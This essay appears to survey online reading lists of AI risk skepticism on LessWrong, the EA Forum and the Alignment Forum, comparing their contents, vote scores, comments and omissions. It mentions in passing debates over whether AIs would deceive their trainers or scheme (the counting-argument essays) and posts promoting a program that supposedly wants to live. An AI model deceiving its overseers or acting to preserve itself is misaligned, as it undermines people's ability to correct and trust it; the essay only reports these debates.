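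In March 2023 a LessWrong user called DavidW set up *Object-Level AI Risk Skepticism*, a page that gathers posts on the subject. "Object-level" means that the skepticism concerns AI itself rather than, for example, the motives of people who worry about it. DavidW had recently argued that AIs are very unlikely to deceive their trainers by default, and most of the prominent posts on the page concern the goals that training produces. In January 2025 another user shortened the page's name to *AI Risk Skepticism*. By early 2026 it had more than 30 entries, one of which was Vinding's whole list.

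The change of subject made sense because Ngo and Carlsmith had restated the case for danger without assuming a sudden jump in AI capability. A reader could accept all of Hanson's criticism and still have to answer Carlsmith's six premises. Critics could also now write about real trained systems, because language models existed.

Commenters on DavidW's *Linkpost A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* (2023) disagreed about what "foom" means. One found it hard to see how the skeptics could be right. This reader argued that if a group of AI researchers as good as humans built a better group, which built a better one still, progress would probably stop only far above the human level. Another replied that this was closer to what Hanson expected, because "foom" means a single system improving itself. A third reader asked for a top ten from the list.

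The EA Forum's page, *AI risk skepticism*, is older and much longer. Aaron Gertler created it in December 2020, according to its edit history (EA Forum, 2020), and others later added Vinding's list and Thorstad's blog series on exaggerated claims about AI risk. By July 2026, it had well over a hundred posts. Many argue that human-level AI is far off, that AI investment is a bubble or that economic growth won't explode. Someone who believes all this can still accept both theses, and these forecasts go out of date quickly. The page also includes posts that defend the case for AI risk, such as *The AI people have been right a lot*.

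A few people have tried to be more selective. The EA Forum user Vasco Grilo collected the essays of a single critic in *titotal on AI risk scepticism* (2024) and ranked them when a reader asked which were most useful. One of titotal's arguments is that any AI will find some tasks too hard, and that people can make "subjugate humanity" one of them by adding constraints to the AI's goal. Elias's *Reading List* includes both intuitive and formal arguments. The formal ones come from a 2026 conference on general AI and borrow from neuroscience and the mathematics of changing systems.

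Gyges, who compared the case for doom with creationism, also posted an annotated list on LessWrong in 2026. Gyges looked for entries that overlap as little as possible and that would each make doom considerably more likely if wrong. Many are blog posts by Millidge, who argues in one that a model learns human values from what people write with almost no extra effort. The list also includes a paper by Bostrom that weighs the risks of superintelligence against the deaths it might prevent, but in the passage Gyges quotes, Bostrom doesn't retract the orthogonality or instrumental convergence thesis.

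Gyges returns to foom, arguing that present AI needs far too much electricity and hardware for a system in a basement to outgrow society. A commenter pointed out that the human brain needs much less, and Gyges had already called energy efficiency the shakiest point on the list. The same commenter thought the main danger had moved from basements to companies that automate their own research. Others complained that Gyges mostly argues against the claim that doom is inevitable, while many worried people say only that it is likely. The complaint is fair, because doom could be far from certain and still have a 20 or 50 percent chance of happening.

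### What the points and comments show

Some of the critical essays appear on LessWrong, the EA Forum and the Alignment Forum, and each site scores them separately. The table compares the scores of four essays, and its last column comes from the Alignment Forum's *Object-Level AI Risk Skepticism*.

| Essay | LessWrong, early 2026 | EA Forum, mid-2026 | Alignment Forum, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
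| Grace's counterarguments | 375 points, 125 comments | 287 points, 23 comments | 91 points |
| Pope's objections to Yudkowsky | 363 points, 233 comments | 166 points, 21 comments | 79 points |
| Pope on evolution and the sharp left turn | 214 points, 65 comments | 43 points, 2 comments | 67 points |
| Belrose and Pope on counting arguments | 111 points, 200 comments | 84 points, 15 comments | 25 points |

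These figures are good evidence that LessWrong's readers notice criticism and want to see more of it, but a score doesn't show how much readers disagreed. If every vote counts for two points, an essay can reach 100 with 50 votes for it and none against, or with 110 for it and 60 against.

The scores depend on who votes. On LessWrong, Pope's essay on evolution has nearly twice as many points as the essay on counting arguments, but on the EA Forum it has only about half as many. Scores may also depend on whether a post is the original or a link. The 2022 essay on how people confuse different versions of the orthogonality thesis has 142 points on the EA Forum, where it first appeared, and only 9 on LessWrong, where DavidW posted a link to it.

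Belrose and Pope's essay has almost two comments for every point, while Grace's has one for every three points. Defenders of the counting argument disputed Belrose and Pope's essay at length, which fits its high ratio of comments to points. But an essay can also attract comments because it has obvious faults. One entry on LessWrong's page has 28 points and 129 comments, and its author says in the title that he no longer endorses that version.

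Scores continue to change for years. At some point between March and December 2024, Grace's essay had 369 points and 124 comments, and Belrose and Pope's had 99 points and 178 comments. Both scores have risen since then. Over the same period, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, by Jacob Cannell, fell from 109 points to 91 and received no new comments.

### What the lists leave out

Most of the academic philosophy is missing from LessWrong's page. In early 2026 it had a post by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, but nothing by Müller and Cannon, Gallow, Thorstad, Sharadin or Tarsney, although Cannon and Gallow had both presented their papers on LessWrong. The page also lacks the review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil of the unstated assumptions behind predictions of existential risk from AI. It includes Turner's essay against his own earlier reasoning, but not the philosophers'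 separate objections to his theorems.

The page also leaves out several important posts from LessWrong itself, including Shah's and Thornley's on coherence and Taylor's on orthogonality. This is probably because the page collects doubts about the danger, while these writers criticize one argument for it and may still think the danger is real. The page's readers therefore see many objections about training and almost none about whether rationality makes an AI pursue goals.

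Users decide what goes on the Alignment Forum's *AI Risk Skepticism* page, and they often add their own work. Its edit history shows that Belrose added both the essay on counting arguments and her own video about Bostrom. Users seem to remove little, and the page still lists two posts, with one point each, promoting a program that supposedly wants to live.

The page also omits the main replies, including Jenner and Treutlein's reply to Grace, and Mowshowitz's reply to Pope. A page about skepticism doesn't have to include them, but a reader could easily conclude that nobody had answered. The comments make up for some of this, mainly on LessWrong. Pope's essay on evolution has 65 comments there and two on the EA Forum, so someone who reads it on the EA Forum could miss most of the discussion.

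Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began a list of replies to critics two years before Vinding's list. *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015) links to answers to at least six people on Vinding's list, including Pinker and the AI researcher François Chollet. A short label after each reply gives its subject. One of the most common is "malevolence confusion", for critics who think the worry is that machines will turn evil. Instrumental convergence comes up in only a few.

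A reader asked Muehlhauser whether anyone had answered an article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, which is also on Vinding's list. Muehlhauser knew of no reply. Another reader said that an index by argument would be more helpful than one by author. Vinding's list would also be more helpful if it were organized by argument, since it has 39 entries under Hanson's name and doesn't show which of them concern an AI's goals and which concern only its speed.
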